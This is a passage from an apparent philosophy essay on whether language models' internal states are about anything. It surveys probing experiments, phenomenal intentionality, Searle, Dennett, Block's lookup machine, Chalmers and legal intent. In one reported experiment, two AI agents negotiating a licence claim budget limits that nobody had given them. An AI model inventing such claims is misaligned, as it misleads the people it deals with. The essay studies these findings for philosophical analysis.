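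In 2025 Vafa and different colleagues tried the same idea on physics. They trained a network on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, and looked for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The formulas they found were nonsense, and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

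This failure may depend on how the network is trained. Ziming Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, report that a similar network does develop states corresponding to Newton's forces when it is given only a planet's last few positions. When given a longer history, it instead fits an ellipse to the path, as Kepler did.

Kepler was thinking about the planets even though he didn't know the law of gravitation, and a tourist who is badly wrong about the streets of Manhattan is still thinking about Manhattan. So while Vafa's results count against the claim that good prediction requires an accurate model of the world, they don't show that the states of his networks are about nothing. They are a problem for the view that the states are about Manhattan *because* they match it, since the impossible city matches them better. Calling the network's map a bad map of Manhattan requires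 appealing to something besides structure, such as the rides that the training data came from or a function the states acquired in training.

### Spiders or the word "spider"

Researchers can establish a good deal with these methods without a theory of content. For example, a state in Sonnet 4.5 carries the information that the animal in the prompt is a spider, and the model uses that state to work out the number of legs. If someone changes the state from spider to ant, the answer changes from eight to six, as one would predict from the number of legs an ant has. Even a philosopher who thinks no machine could represent anything can accept all of this.

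The measurements don't establish that the state is *about* spiders. Gurnee and colleagues identify the "spider" direction by its tendency to make the model produce the word "spider", but their experiments count against the view that it is about the word, because having eight legs is a property of the animal, and a direction identified using an English word can determine an answer in Chinese. Somebody could still reply that the state stands for a cluster of things people write, in several languages, in which spiders have eight legs. In ordinary prompts, information about the animals comes together with information about that writing. Harding remarks that where an experimenter cannot change the information about one property without changing the information about another, there may be no fact of the matter about which of them a state represents.

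Experimenters can separate the two in some cases, as with the miscounted lamp. They could train a model on reports with systematic mistakes, let it check some of them against the world, and see whether its states follow the reports or the world. They would still have to decide which result shows that a state is about the lamp. Harding avoids this decision by stipulating the task that the system performs and defining representation relative to it. She acknowledges that this sidesteps the grounding problem rather than solving it. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, goes further and argues that a language model represents a class of appropriate texts, which its makers have constructed, and doesn't directly represent the world at all. But he is asking what the whole model represents when people use it as a model of something, as they might use a climate model, so his answer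 leaves open what a single state inside it is about.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea thinks there isn't yet a strong consensus on what representation is. He favours theories on which an internal state represents something if it has a relation to the world that the system can exploit and takes part in internal processes that serve some task or function. On such a theory, the swap from spider to ant is strong evidence that the model has a representation, and the main thing left to show is that the relevant function concerns spiders and not just text.

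The swap would not have persuaded Searle. The man in the Chinese room could carry it out by arithmetic and hand out a 6 instead of an 8. The systems reply is as good an answer to this as it was to the original argument, but further swaps could not refute Searle, because he already accepts that the right symbols produce the right answers.

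## Consciousness as the source of aboutness

Searle's argument that running a program is not enough for intentionality left him without a usable necessary condition for it. Ten years later, in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (Searle, 1990), he offered one, arguing that a state has intrinsic intentionality only if it is conscious or could become conscious.

A state is conscious, in the sense relevant here, if there is something it is like to be in it, as when someone tastes an apple. Mendelovici and Bourget (2022), in *Consciousness and Intentionality*, explain that philosophers had for decades assumed that consciousness had little to do with aboutness. A growing number now think that aboutness comes from consciousness. On their view, someone who has the experience of seeing a red cube is in a state about a red cube just by having that experience, whether or not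 there is a cube and whatever her history. They call aboutness that arises this way phenomenal intentionality.

### Strong, moderate and weak forms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes three claims:

- **Strong:** every intentional state has its aboutness in virtue of being conscious.
- **Moderate:** every intentional state either has its aboutness in this way or gets it at least partly from states that do.
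- **Weak:** some intentional states have their aboutness in this way.

Few philosophers hold the strong form. David Pitt and Angela Mendelovici do, and Kriegel (2013) thinks it plausible that Brentano did too. The weak form has many supporters, but it has no consequences for machines because it allows other states to be about things without depending on consciousness.

The moderate form has to explain how an unconscious state gets its aboutness from conscious ones. Five minutes ago you presumably believed that monkeys like bananas, though you weren't thinking about monkeys. Searle holds that this belief is a disposition to have the conscious thought. Others say that it is about monkeys because of its connections with conscious states. Kriegel proposes that it is about monkeys if an ideal interpreter, who is perfectly rational and knows all the relevant facts, would interpret it that way.

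On Searle's proposal, an unconscious machine's states are about nothing, because they cannot produce conscious thoughts. But they could still have derived intentionality on Kriegel's proposal, because the consciousness it requires is the interpreter's.

### Experiential duplicates

Horgan and Tienson (2002) call two creatures phenomenal duplicates if their experiences are exactly alike throughout their existence. Your duplicate might be a brain in a vat, with a computer stimulating its nerves just as the world stimulates yours. The argument that you and it share thoughts goes like this:

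1. You have the experience of seeing a picture hanging crooked, and so does your duplicate.
2. Each experience is accurate only if there is a picture in front of the one who has it and the picture is crooked.
3. You both accept what you seem to see, and accepting it feels the same and seems to lead to the same actions. So you both believe that there is a crooked picture.
4. The same is true of thoughts about things you don't perceive, such as wondering whether to cook meatloaf for dinner.
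5. So you share a great deal of content. Since experience is all that you are bound to have in common, experience must determine this content.

If you think about Bill Clinton, your thought refers to him. The matching thought of your duplicate on Twin Earth refers to somebody else, and that of a brain in a vat refers to nobody. Horgan and Tienson accept this, but they say that the content all three share determines what would count as the person each has in mind. Loar, in *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, also separates intentionality from reference. He imagines an isolated duplicate of his own brain and finds that its thoughts seem to be directed at outside things just as his are, even if they refer to nothing. On this view, Kripke and Putnam were right about reference, but a thought can be directed at something without referring to anything.

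This account deals well with error and with things that don't exist. If the crooked picture is a hologram, the experience is wrong about what is there, and someone who hallucinates a horrifying animal is still thinking of an animal. The account also implies that Swampman has thoughts if he is conscious.

Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, object that the argument requires content and experience to vary together but doesn't establish that they do, and they doubt that experience determines even perceptual beliefs. Step 3 is the weak one. Someone who thinks a belief needs a history or a connection with the world will say that the brain in the vat only seems to itself to have beliefs about pictures. Even if experience and content always varied together, experience might depend on content and not the other way round. Brie Gertler made this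 point against a similar argument by Charles Siewert.

The argument's main limitation for machines is that it supports only the weak form. If it succeeds, the right kind of consciousness is sufficient for aboutness, but it gives no reason to think that an unconscious state can't be about anything.

### Wrong contents and indeterminate contents

Defenders of the view argue that consciousness is also necessary for intentionality by trying to show that nothing else can produce it. Mendelovici compares what experience is like with the predictions of tracking theories, which include Dretske's and Fodor's causal theories as well as teleosemantics. When someone looks at a ripe tomato, her visual state tracks something like the tomato's disposition to reflect light of certain wavelengths. A tracking theory therefore implies that her experience represents that disposition. But she seems to see a simple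 quality spread over the tomato's skin. If physical surfaces don't have such qualities, no one's brain can have tracked them. In a review essay on Mendelovici's book, Woodward describes this mismatch as a symptom of a deeper problem, which is that causal relations alone can't make one thing be about another.

A tracking theorist can answer that an experience may represent a property without revealing what the property consists in. When we look at a glass of water, we see H₂O, even though it doesn't look like H₂O. This answer makes the colour case inconclusive. The case also depends on introspection, so we can't use it to check whether a tracking theory assigns the wrong contents to a machine.

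Another argument is that only consciousness can make contents precise enough. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts, so causes and behaviour seem unable to settle which a person is thinking about. Kripke's example was the rule "quus", which gives the same results as "plus" for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 has done nothing to show whether she means plus or quus by "plus". Horgan and Tienson reply that thinking about rabbits feels different from thinking about rabbit parts.

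That reply requires even abstract thoughts to have a distinctive feel. Horgan and Tienson support this with the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring", which sounds the same on both readings but seems different when the meaning switches. Critics attribute the difference to mental images and emotions. Robert Wilson twice tried thinking that George Bush was president. The first time, images of a speech on CNN came with the thought, but the second time he noticed nothing distinctive, so introspection evidently gives different people different answers.

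Adam Pautz has pointed out another drawback of the argument. If all the physical facts together leave it open whether someone means rabbits, and consciousness settles it, then consciousness is not physical. Anyone who thinks people are wholly physical must therefore say that some physical facts do rule out that the person means rabbit parts. We can then reasonably ask whether similar facts could hold of a computer.

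### Searle's connection principle

Searle argues that intentionality requires consciousness because every intentional state represents its object under some aspect, which he calls its aspectual shape. A belief might represent Venus as the evening star, for example, and not as the morning star. He argues that no facts about neurons or behaviour could determine the aspect of an unconscious state, and that only consciousness can. He concludes that an unconscious state has an aspect only through its ability to cause a conscious one, which he calls the connection principle.

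A sleeping astronomer's beliefs about Venus pass Searle's test because she can wake up and think them. The rules of grammar that linguists attribute to speakers' brains fail it if nobody could become conscious of following them. Searle concludes that there are no such unconscious rules, only brain mechanisms that produce speech that fits a pattern. In his view, much of cognitive science is speculation about neurophysiology.

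Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that no reading of "could become conscious" is both plausible and strong enough to threaten cognitive science. If an injury permanently cuts a memory off from consciousness, and "could" covers only what the damaged brain can do, the memory is no longer about anything. If "could" also covers what the brain could do after repairs, one has to explain why it doesn't cover rewiring a brain to make a rule of grammar conscious. The same question arises for a language model, since engineers can add almost anything to one.

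*Searle's unconscious mind* (2000) raises a more serious problem. An unconscious state may be able to cause a conscious state with a certain aspect, but that doesn't give the unconscious state that aspect now, just as a seed that can grow into a red flower isn't itself red. Yet the unconscious state must have the aspect now to explain what the person does.

### Thought and perception without consciousness

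The main objection to this approach is that much thought and perception seems to be unconscious. In 1991 Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues described a patient with brain damage who couldn't report the angle of a slot but turned a card to the correct angle when posting it through. The usual explanation is that a pathway in her brain represented the angle without her being conscious of it. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality have three replies.

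Mendelovici denies that such states are really about anything. Everyone agrees that they track the slot and guide the hand, and that scientists are right to treat them as if they represented an angle. She and the scientists disagree only about whether the states really represent one. She, Pitt and Galen Strawson say something similar about standing beliefs, which they don't consider contentful states.

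A defender of the strong form can easily extend this reply to machines by saying that the Claude models in the spider-and-ant experiment only work *as if* they represented spiders. The position is consistent, but it implies that states which merely seem to represent explain a great deal of intelligent behaviour, in people as well as in machines. That makes it harder to see what real aboutness would add to the explanation.

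David Bourget and Pitt suggest instead that some of these states may be conscious without our being aware of them. That might save the strong form, but it weakens any confident denial that machines have intentionality. If people can't detect some of their own experiences, it is hard to see how an engineer could rule out experiences in a neural network.

The moderate form allows a third reply, that unconscious states derive their aboutness from conscious ones. This works best for beliefs that a person can call to mind. It works less well for a man who sincerely thinks that women are as able as men but regularly treats them as less able, because his behaviour suggests an unconscious belief that conflicts with his conscious thoughts. Christopher Peacocke used a case of this kind against the view that a belief is a disposition to have the matching conscious thought.

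*Understanding without Consciousness* (2026) rejects the requirement. It argues that language models respond to the structure of meaning and therefore have a genuine form of semantic intelligence without any experience. It adds that accepting this requires revising the inherited concept of understanding. A defender of the strong form could grant the facts about the models but keep the inherited concept, so the dispute is partly about what to call "understanding".

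### Explaining one mystery by another

*Consciousness & intentionality (and terminology)* opens with two problems that bother philosophers of mind: how to give a naturalistic account of intentionality, and how to give one of consciousness. Explaining intentionality by consciousness may seem to make no progress.

Consciousness may be the source of aboutness even if nobody can explain consciousness. Newton explained the tides by gravity without being able to explain gravity. But he could calculate the strength of gravity from masses and distances, then check the result against the tides. We have no comparable way to calculate what experiences a system has, so the theory is of little help in deciding whether an unfamiliar system's states are about anything.

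The theory that aboutness comes from consciousness doesn't exclude its rivals. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, consciousness might itself consist in tracking or in functional roles. Aboutness would then still come from consciousness, and a machine with the right causal connections or organization would have both.

### Waiting for an answer about machine consciousness

If the strong form is true, whether a machine thinks about anything depends on whether it is conscious, and experts disagree about that too. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in early 2025 about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimate of the probability that such systems are possible in principle was 90 per cent. This estimate concerns what could be built and does not show whether existing chatbots are conscious. Caviola explains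 in PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?* that few people research the subject professionally, so the sample also included general AI experts and successful forecasters.

The theories lead to conflicting conclusions. According to *AI and Consciousness*, integrated information theory may imply that some current AI systems are already slightly conscious. In 2023, Chalmers more cautiously put the chance of a conscious AI within a decade at about 25 per cent. *Digital Consciousness Model Results and Key Takeaways*, published in 2026, combines several theories because experts disagree about what consciousness is and what it requires, and it describes its conclusions as uncertain. Some evidence is hard to interpret without a theory. For example, the "workspace" that Gurnee and colleagues found in language models is evidence of consciousness only if a workspace is related to consciousness.

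*the state of ai consciousness research* surveys experiments on the premise that researchers can use the methods of cognitive science now to narrow the range of plausible answers, without first explaining why there is any experience at all. This premise reflects the same hope for consciousness as for intentionality, that an incomplete theory might be enough.

If the strong form is true, we can conclude that a machine without consciousness has no states that are about anything, even if we don't know how brains produce consciousness or how consciousness produces aboutness. Someone who accepts the strong form and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a certain chatbot is conscious should put the chance that it thinks about anything at no more than 5 per cent. If the moderate form is true, an unconscious machine could have at most derived intentionality.

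Defenders of the strong form usually apply it only to intentional states that actually exist, and they allow that intentionality without consciousness is possible. Their evidence comes from human minds. So good independent evidence that an unconscious machine had thoughts would count against the strong form, and nobody could dismiss that evidence just by citing the theory.

Showing that a language model is conscious would not be enough to show that its words mean anything to it. Krzanowski, in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that even a conscious model might not mean anything by its words, and compares it with someone who copies hieroglyphs. The copyist is conscious and has a goal, but that doesn't give the signs any meaning for him. The man in the Chinese room is also conscious, and he doesn't understand the Chinese symbols he handles.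 The copyist does have thoughts about shapes and ink, so the example doesn't separate consciousness from aboutness in general. But it does mean that if a conscious language model wrote about spiders, one would still have to ask whether its experience was of spiders or only of tokens.

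## Behaviour as evidence and as the basis of aboutness

When a dog fetches its lead and barks at the door, its owner concludes that it wants a walk, without needing a theory of consciousness or content. People judge one another in much the same way. If behaviour is enough evidence of what people and dogs want or think, it might be enough for machines too.

### Dogs and robots

In his 1980 paper, Searle argued that it is reasonable to credit dogs, apes and monkeys with intentionality, for two reasons. The first is that we can't make sense of their behaviour without it. The second is that they are made of similar stuff to us, as we can see from their eyes, noses and skin. This similarity lets us suppose that the same sort of behaviour has the same sort of cause.

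He also conceded that if a robot behaved just like a person over a wide range of situations, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with intentionality without first inspecting its computer, provided that we knew nothing more about it. But once he knew that a program explained its behaviour, he would regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy".

A language model runs on silicon chips rather than a brain, and it shares no ancestry with us that would make its sentences likely to come about as ours do. This removes one reason to believe that it thinks, but it is only a weak reason to believe that it doesn't, since Searle himself allowed that Martians with different brains might have thoughts.

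The other ground is harder to apply. According to *AI Deception* (2023), attributing beliefs and desires to language models is a powerful way to predict their varied answers, and many functionalists count this success as evidence that the models have beliefs and goals. Searle would say that the program already explains the answers. In a sense it does, because the parameters and the input determine the probability of every token. But nobody can predict a model's advice about a leaking tap by reading billions of parameters. And if neuroscientists could explain a dog's behaviour cell by cell, its owner would still think that it wanted to go for walks.

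Searle would reply that brain cells have the power to produce thoughts and programs don't. But his argument that running a program is not enough leaves room for other sources of thought, so finding a program in the robot can't establish that the robot has no thoughts. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) make a similar complaint in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* about people who call language models "just next-token predictors". They argue that such people need to specify a critical capacity and show that the models lack it.

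Searle briefly dismissed the objection that we also know other people's minds only by their behaviour. He said the problem was what he attributes to other people when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. That reply was fair in a dispute about whether understanding consists in running a program. It doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular machine understands, because that person needs to know how to tell.

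### Signs of thought learned from human writing

A different objection applies to language models but not to dogs. People fill their writing with expressions of belief, doubt and desire, and developers train language models to continue such writing. A model will therefore show the signs of thought whether or not it thinks. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews have raised this objection about sentience, the capacity for feelings such as pain. Shanahan (2022) warned in *Talking About Large Language Models* that the better the models imitate human language, the more easily people will overestimate how human they are.

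Probability theory makes the objection exact. If E is a piece of behaviour, it changes the odds that a system thinks according to the rule

odds after E = odds before E × P(E | it thinks) / P(E | it doesn't think).

If a chatbot writes "I've been thinking about what you said," that is little evidence that it has been thinking. People often write this, so a network trained to imitate them would probably write it whether or not it had been thinking. *Agentic Large Language Models* likewise treats what models report about themselves as weak evidence. A dog's behaviour with the lead is better evidence that it wants a walk, because the dog has never read a description of wanting one, and its behaviour is much harder to explain if it wants nothing.

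This objection removes evidence for thought without giving evidence against it. Children also learn from other people when to say "I think", and that doesn't mean they have no thoughts to report. Thinking might even be the best way to imitate a thinker. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) quotes Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's suggestion that beliefs "might very well be helpful for making good predictions about tokens". If so, whether language models have beliefs would be largely an empirical question. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) considers arguments that explain away the behaviour by its origins and arguments that the models' abilities break down on unfamiliar tasks, and finds neither kind decisive.

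The obvious response is to look for behaviour that imitation would not produce. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, so a system that correctly multiplies randomly chosen pairs cannot be repeating answers from its training texts. A more revealing test might use a newly invented game with rules that contradict those of familiar games. To play it well, a system would have to keep track of a position that no one had described.

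Success at such a game would rule out repetition but not every kind of imitation, because the model might be applying general habits of play learned from texts about other games. But people do that too, and nobody takes it to show that they aren't thinking about the game in front of them. So the objection is strong against a model's remarks about its own mind and much weaker against its success at new tasks. Still, a pocket calculator with a long enough display can multiply 20-digit numbers it has never been given before, and few people would say it has thoughts about them.

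### Two experiments with agents

*The Phantom Agent*, by the legal scholars Gervais and Nay, reports two experiments with AI agents, systems that carry out a task through many actions without step-by-step instructions. In one, an agent had to build a small web server that checks its users' identities. Over 50 trials, the test environment introduced faults in random order, such as missing software, refused permissions and a corrupted settings file. The agent hardly ever just repeated a failed command. It tried other methods, sometimes changing programming language or writing its own cryptographic code. It never substituted a different goal, even when it gave up. It finished more often when all the faults occurred together than when there were few, apparently because small repairs could not work and it started again with a new design.

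In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. The buyer's instructions were to keep the cost down and obtain the source code, and the seller's were to maximize revenue and protect its intellectual property. They reached an agreement every time. They opened with extreme offers and claimed budget limits that nobody had given them.

If the objection about training text is right, the negotiations provide little evidence of thought, since writing about haggling is full of invented budget limits. The server trials provide more evidence. Programmers have described all of these faults online, but the agent had to respond to the particular faults in each run, so something inside it must have kept track of them. Both results call for caution because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, designed and ran the experiments and did the initial evaluation with little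 human steering.

### The intentional stance

So far, behaviour has been evidence of something else. Dennett held the stronger view that a system has beliefs and desires if one can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent that has them, and that there is no further fact to discover. He called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance.

He contrasted the intentional stance with two others. From the physical stance, one predicts what a thing will do from its composition and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as its makers intended, for example that an alarm clock will ring at the time it is set for. The intentional stance requires no knowledge of the materials or the design. Its four steps apply as follows to a chess program and to a language model that manages a user's files. The user has told the model that the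 sales figures are in a folder called "March", but has since moved them without saying so.

| Step | Chess program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Treat it as a rational agent | It will choose moves for good reasons | It will choose actions for good reasons |
| Work out what it ought to believe | It knows the rules and the position, in which one move gives checkmate | It believes that the figures are in "March" |
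| Work out what it ought to want | It wants to win | It wants to summarize the figures for the user |
| Predict what it will do | It will play the mating move | It will look in "March" and, finding nothing, search elsewhere |

The chess prediction works for almost any competent program, whatever its code. The prediction about the files relies on attributing a false belief to the model, so the intentional stance allows for misrepresentation without a theory of how a state inside the model comes to be about a folder.

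The third step is less straightforward for a language model. Developers first train it to predict text, but assuming that it wants to predict text barely helps us predict where it will look for the sales figures. Assuming that it wants to help the user works much better, at least after further training has rewarded helpful answers. It is also doubtful that a model is rational when it defends a promise in one conversation and an excuse for breaking it in another. The philosopher Stephen Stich objected long ago that people are often irrational too, and that it is hard to determine what they believe by Dennett's method when they are.

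A critic might accept all of these predictions and call them a useful heuristic. *Can AI systems have free will?* considers the objection that AI systems only behave *as if* they had beliefs and are really just mechanisms. In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett answered a similar doubt about people. He imagined Martians who could predict every movement on Earth from physics alone, including the exact finger movements by which a stockbroker orders shares. But they would miss that he could have placed the same order by telephone, in writing or in countless other ways, with the same effect on the market. Dennett concluded that beliefs and desires belong to a real pattern in what people do, which anyone who described only the particles would overlook.

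The argument shows that we can describe some patterns only in terms of beliefs and desires, but not that having beliefs is nothing more than fitting such a pattern. Dennett needs this second claim if prediction is to settle whether a machine thinks.

Less radical theories of belief can also support attributing beliefs to machines. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents, which combine a language model with stored sentences that record plans and observations. It argues that these agents can have beliefs if having a belief means being disposed to act and reason in certain ways. But it accepts that a psychofunctionalist, who identifies beliefs by the roles that scientific psychology discovers in people, may disagree because the agents' internal organization is so unlike ours.

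### The thermostat

In 1979 the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". A thermostat that switches the heating on behaves as though it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. If a system has beliefs whenever its behaviour can be described this way, then thermostats have beliefs.

Searle argued that any theory implying that thermostats have beliefs is thereby refuted. In his view, the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. Real beliefs, he said, can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious, and nothing in a thermostat corresponds to any of this. If telephones and light switches also have minds, he argued, a theory of mind no longer explains what distinguishes minds from other things. He thought we say that an automatic door "knows" when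 to open only because tools are extensions of our own purposes.

Dennett could reply that taking the intentional stance towards the thermostat gains us nothing, because anyone who knows that it turns the heating on below 18 °C can predict everything it does without attributing a desire for warmth to it. He also observed that such a simple device has little connection to temperature in particular, because the same mechanism could regulate something else if it were attached differently. As engineers give it more ways of sensing and raising the room's temperature, fewer other interpretations fit its states. Dennett saw no moment in this process at which a mere thermostat becomes something that really represents the world.

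This reply explains why the thermostat is a poor candidate, but it doesn't save the claim that prediction is all there is to belief. Whether the intentional stance is useful depends partly on what else we know and how fast we can calculate, and it would be strange if a dog lost its beliefs when somebody found a better way to predict its behaviour. DeVita objects in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that the view ascribes mental states to too many artificial systems.

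Searle's objection is also limited, because his certainty that thermostats have no beliefs comes from how little they do, and it doesn't carry over to a system that writes programs and answers questions about those programs. He admitted that he was rejecting McCarthy's claim without argument.

### A machine that looks up every answer

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that behaves intelligently without being intelligent. Programmers list every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour of typing. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation in the list that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine could talk about anything for an hour, yet Block thought it was no more intelligent than a toaster and that any intelligence in its answers belonged to the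 programmers.

Dennett replied that nobody could build a machine that stores all its conversations in advance. In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) calculated how much storage such a machine would need for conversations of only 100 words with a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of that length, and storing a 100-word answer to each takes about 1,300 bits, so the whole list takes about 10⁴⁰³ bits. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A language model with 100 billion parameters of 16 bits each occupies 1.6 × 10¹² bits, so it can't have stored its conversations in advance and has to work out most of its answers.

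No machine that people will ever meet converses by looking everything up, so the possibility of one needn't worry anyone who takes good conversation as a sign of thought. This is a good defence of behaviour as evidence, but it doesn't defend the view that belief *consists* in behaving predictably. That view is a claim about what belief is, so a single imaginary case of the right behaviour without belief would refute it, however large the machine had to be.

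Dennett also replied, more radically, that nothing could behave like a thinking, conscious person in every way and yet have no inner life. In his view, consciousness is a matter of what a system can do. This reply protects the theory only by assuming what Block's example calls into question, so it won't persuade anyone who shares Block's intuition.

Another response to Block's machine is to let the interpreter look inside it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, recalls two versions of "radical interpretation", a philosophical programme from the 1970s. Davidson asked how to work out what a stranger believes, wants and means from his behaviour alone. David Lewis imagined a man named Karl and allowed the interpreter to know every physical fact about him, which would reveal whether he was looking up his answers. Excluding Block's machine because it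 looks up its answers seems right, but it means giving up the claim that behaviour is enough. The interpreter then has to know which kinds of inner workings go with real beliefs, as in the experiments on internal states.

### From answering questions to having beliefs

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that systems like ChatGPT have understanding, beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions in the full sense. They think that philosophers go wrong by starting either from computational details or from a theory of mind. Their own starting point is what anyone can observe, for instance that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. They then rely on connections between mental capacities:

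1. ChatGPT answers questions.
2. Whoever answers questions knows things.
3. Whoever knows something believes it.
4. So ChatGPT has beliefs.

A similar argument goes from actions to intentions. Cappelen and Dever call their approach evidential and not functionalist, so they can ignore Block's machine, because evidence can be good even if it would be misleading in some imaginary case.

The weak point is the move from the first step to the second. A recorded timetable answers callers' questions about trains in a thin sense, without knowing anything. If "answering" also has a fuller sense that implies knowledge, anyone who doubts that ChatGPT knows things will doubt that it answers questions in that sense. Cappelen and Dever deny that the ordinary description is mere metaphor or pretence. They can fairly ask for a reason to think it is, but Searle has offered reasons, as have Hattiangadi and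 Schoubye, and these need answers.

Cappelen and Dever examine several things that language models supposedly lack, including bodies, contact with the world and intrinsic intentionality. In each case they argue either that the models have it or that thinking doesn't require it, often by pointing out how much human capacities vary. This variation is evidence against the claim that one particular capacity is necessary, but it is less persuasive against the idea that some combination is. A person may think without sight, or without being able to remember recent events, but it doesn't follow that something could think while lacking every capacity that some person has done without.

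### Chalmers on quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers avoids these disputes by introducing new terms. He proposes that the systems people chat with have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system quasi-believes something if one can suitably interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it. Some philosophers define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for quasi-belief and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs.

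Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds the terms useful and suggests that Claude quasi-believes in the importance of animal welfare. He stresses that the terms are a stipulation, not a theory of belief. This limits their use in deciding whether Claude's states are about animals, since even Block's machine would have quasi-beliefs if behaviour were the only test. It also makes the terms safe to use, as long as nobody infers "these are not real beliefs" from "these may not be real beliefs".

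The proposal also raises the question of what has the quasi-beliefs. One model may be holding thousands of conversations at once, and different people may have persuaded it of different things. Chalmers thinks a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. Birch thinks the impression of a lasting conversational partner is an illusion that will lead millions of users to mistakenly attribute consciousness to AI systems. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* disputes his claim that no such partner exists.

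For research on the insides of AI systems, Chalmers instead uses the term "generalized propositional attitudes" for states that work like beliefs or goals, whether or not they belong to a mind. Even a thermostat has them, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a goal of 70. He wants researchers to build systems that log these states in an AI system over time. Identifying active concepts is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" would be active both in a system that represented "Kill humans" and in one that represented "Don't kill humans". Researchers would also need to tell whether a system represents an earthquake as something that has happened or as something to bring about. Engineers have good reason to want such a log even if whether the states are genuinely about anything remains an open question.

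### Generalization as intentionality

Choi goes further and defines intentionality in terms of what a system can do. His measure of a system's intelligence is

I = log₂ N / C,

where N is the number of independent outputs it can produce and C is the length of its complete description in bits. Outputs are independent if knowing one is of almost no help in predicting another. A system "knows" a subject if N grows without limit as the problems get bigger while C stays the same.

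In Choi's example, a table of single-digit products and the rules for carrying take up about 800 bits. There are about 10²ⁿ pairs of n-digit numbers, and log₂ 10²ⁿ is about 6.6n, so the measure I is about 6.6n/800. It is under 0.01 for single digits and about 8 for thousand-digit numbers, and it keeps rising with n. For Block's machine, I is about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ and falls further as the conversations get longer. The measure can distinguish two systems with identical outputs. By Choi's definition, an electronic circuit that adds numbers of up to 32 digits doesn't know addition, because adding longer numbers takes a bigger circuit.

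Choi argues that a system has intentionality if it contains a fixed, finite rule that generates correct and independent outputs over a whole subject. An observer who tests the system detects this rule but doesn't create it. He thinks brains and language models both have such rules, so he rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality. He describes his account as a rival to Searle's view, not as a refutation on Searle's own terms.

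The measure is a good way to tell generalizing from memorizing, but treating it as a measure of aboutness raises two problems. First, a program that only multiplies would have intentionality, which is hardly more plausible than a thermostat having beliefs. Second, outputs are correct only relative to a subject that somebody has specified, just as one circuit can compute "and" or "or" depending on what its voltages stand for. Choi accepts this and says that a system's arrangement has meaning only together with its subject. But if people choose the subject, the meaning depends partly on them, so the system's intentionality is still partly derived.

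Choi also argues that meaning must be readable from a text itself, because the words "the dog barked" carry no trace of whether their writer ever saw a dog. But this shows only that a reader may be unable to tell the two cases apart, not that they are the same. Similarly, Lucy's message and the ants' trail in the sand have identical shapes, but that doesn't show that both refer to Peano.

### Intent in law

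Courts may have to decide the legal consequences of an AI agent's conduct long before philosophers agree on whether the agent meant anything by it. Gervais and Nay argue that courts can do this without settling the philosophical question, because legal intent has never depended only on what someone was thinking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia case of 1954, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had only been joking. The court held him to it because his words and conduct had given the buyer reason to take him seriously. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing to them what their employees knew and intended.

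They propose that courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, depending on five factors:

- how far the system acts on its own initiative
- whether it pursues a goal through obstacles, as the agent in the server trials did
- whether its design encourages people to rely on it
- whether anyone can explain its behaviour
- how risky or vulnerable the setting is

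The same conduct might then count as intentional in a claim for damages but not in a criminal trial. In either case, responsibility would fall on the people and companies that build, deploy or use the system. Gervais and Nay refuse to ascribe a guilty mind to the system itself, because nobody can meaningfully punish or shame it.

This is a convincing account of liability, but it doesn't address aboutness. Zehmer presumably had a definite state of mind when he signed, but the court enforced the contract without relying on it. A court could also enforce a contract that an AI agent had negotiated, even if the agent had no state of mind. Similarly, under American law, the keeper of a dog known to be dangerous can be liable for a bite regardless of the dog's state of mind.

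## Judging machines while the theories disagree

In some cases, we can judge whether a machine's states are about anything without choosing a theory of intentionality. We can check the machine against every serious theory, and if they all give the same answer, that answer holds whichever of them is true. For example, we can deny that a bicycle has opinions without choosing a theory, because it fails on all of them. The method works only if the true theory is among those checked and each theory is complete enough to give an answer.

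### Five conditions on representation

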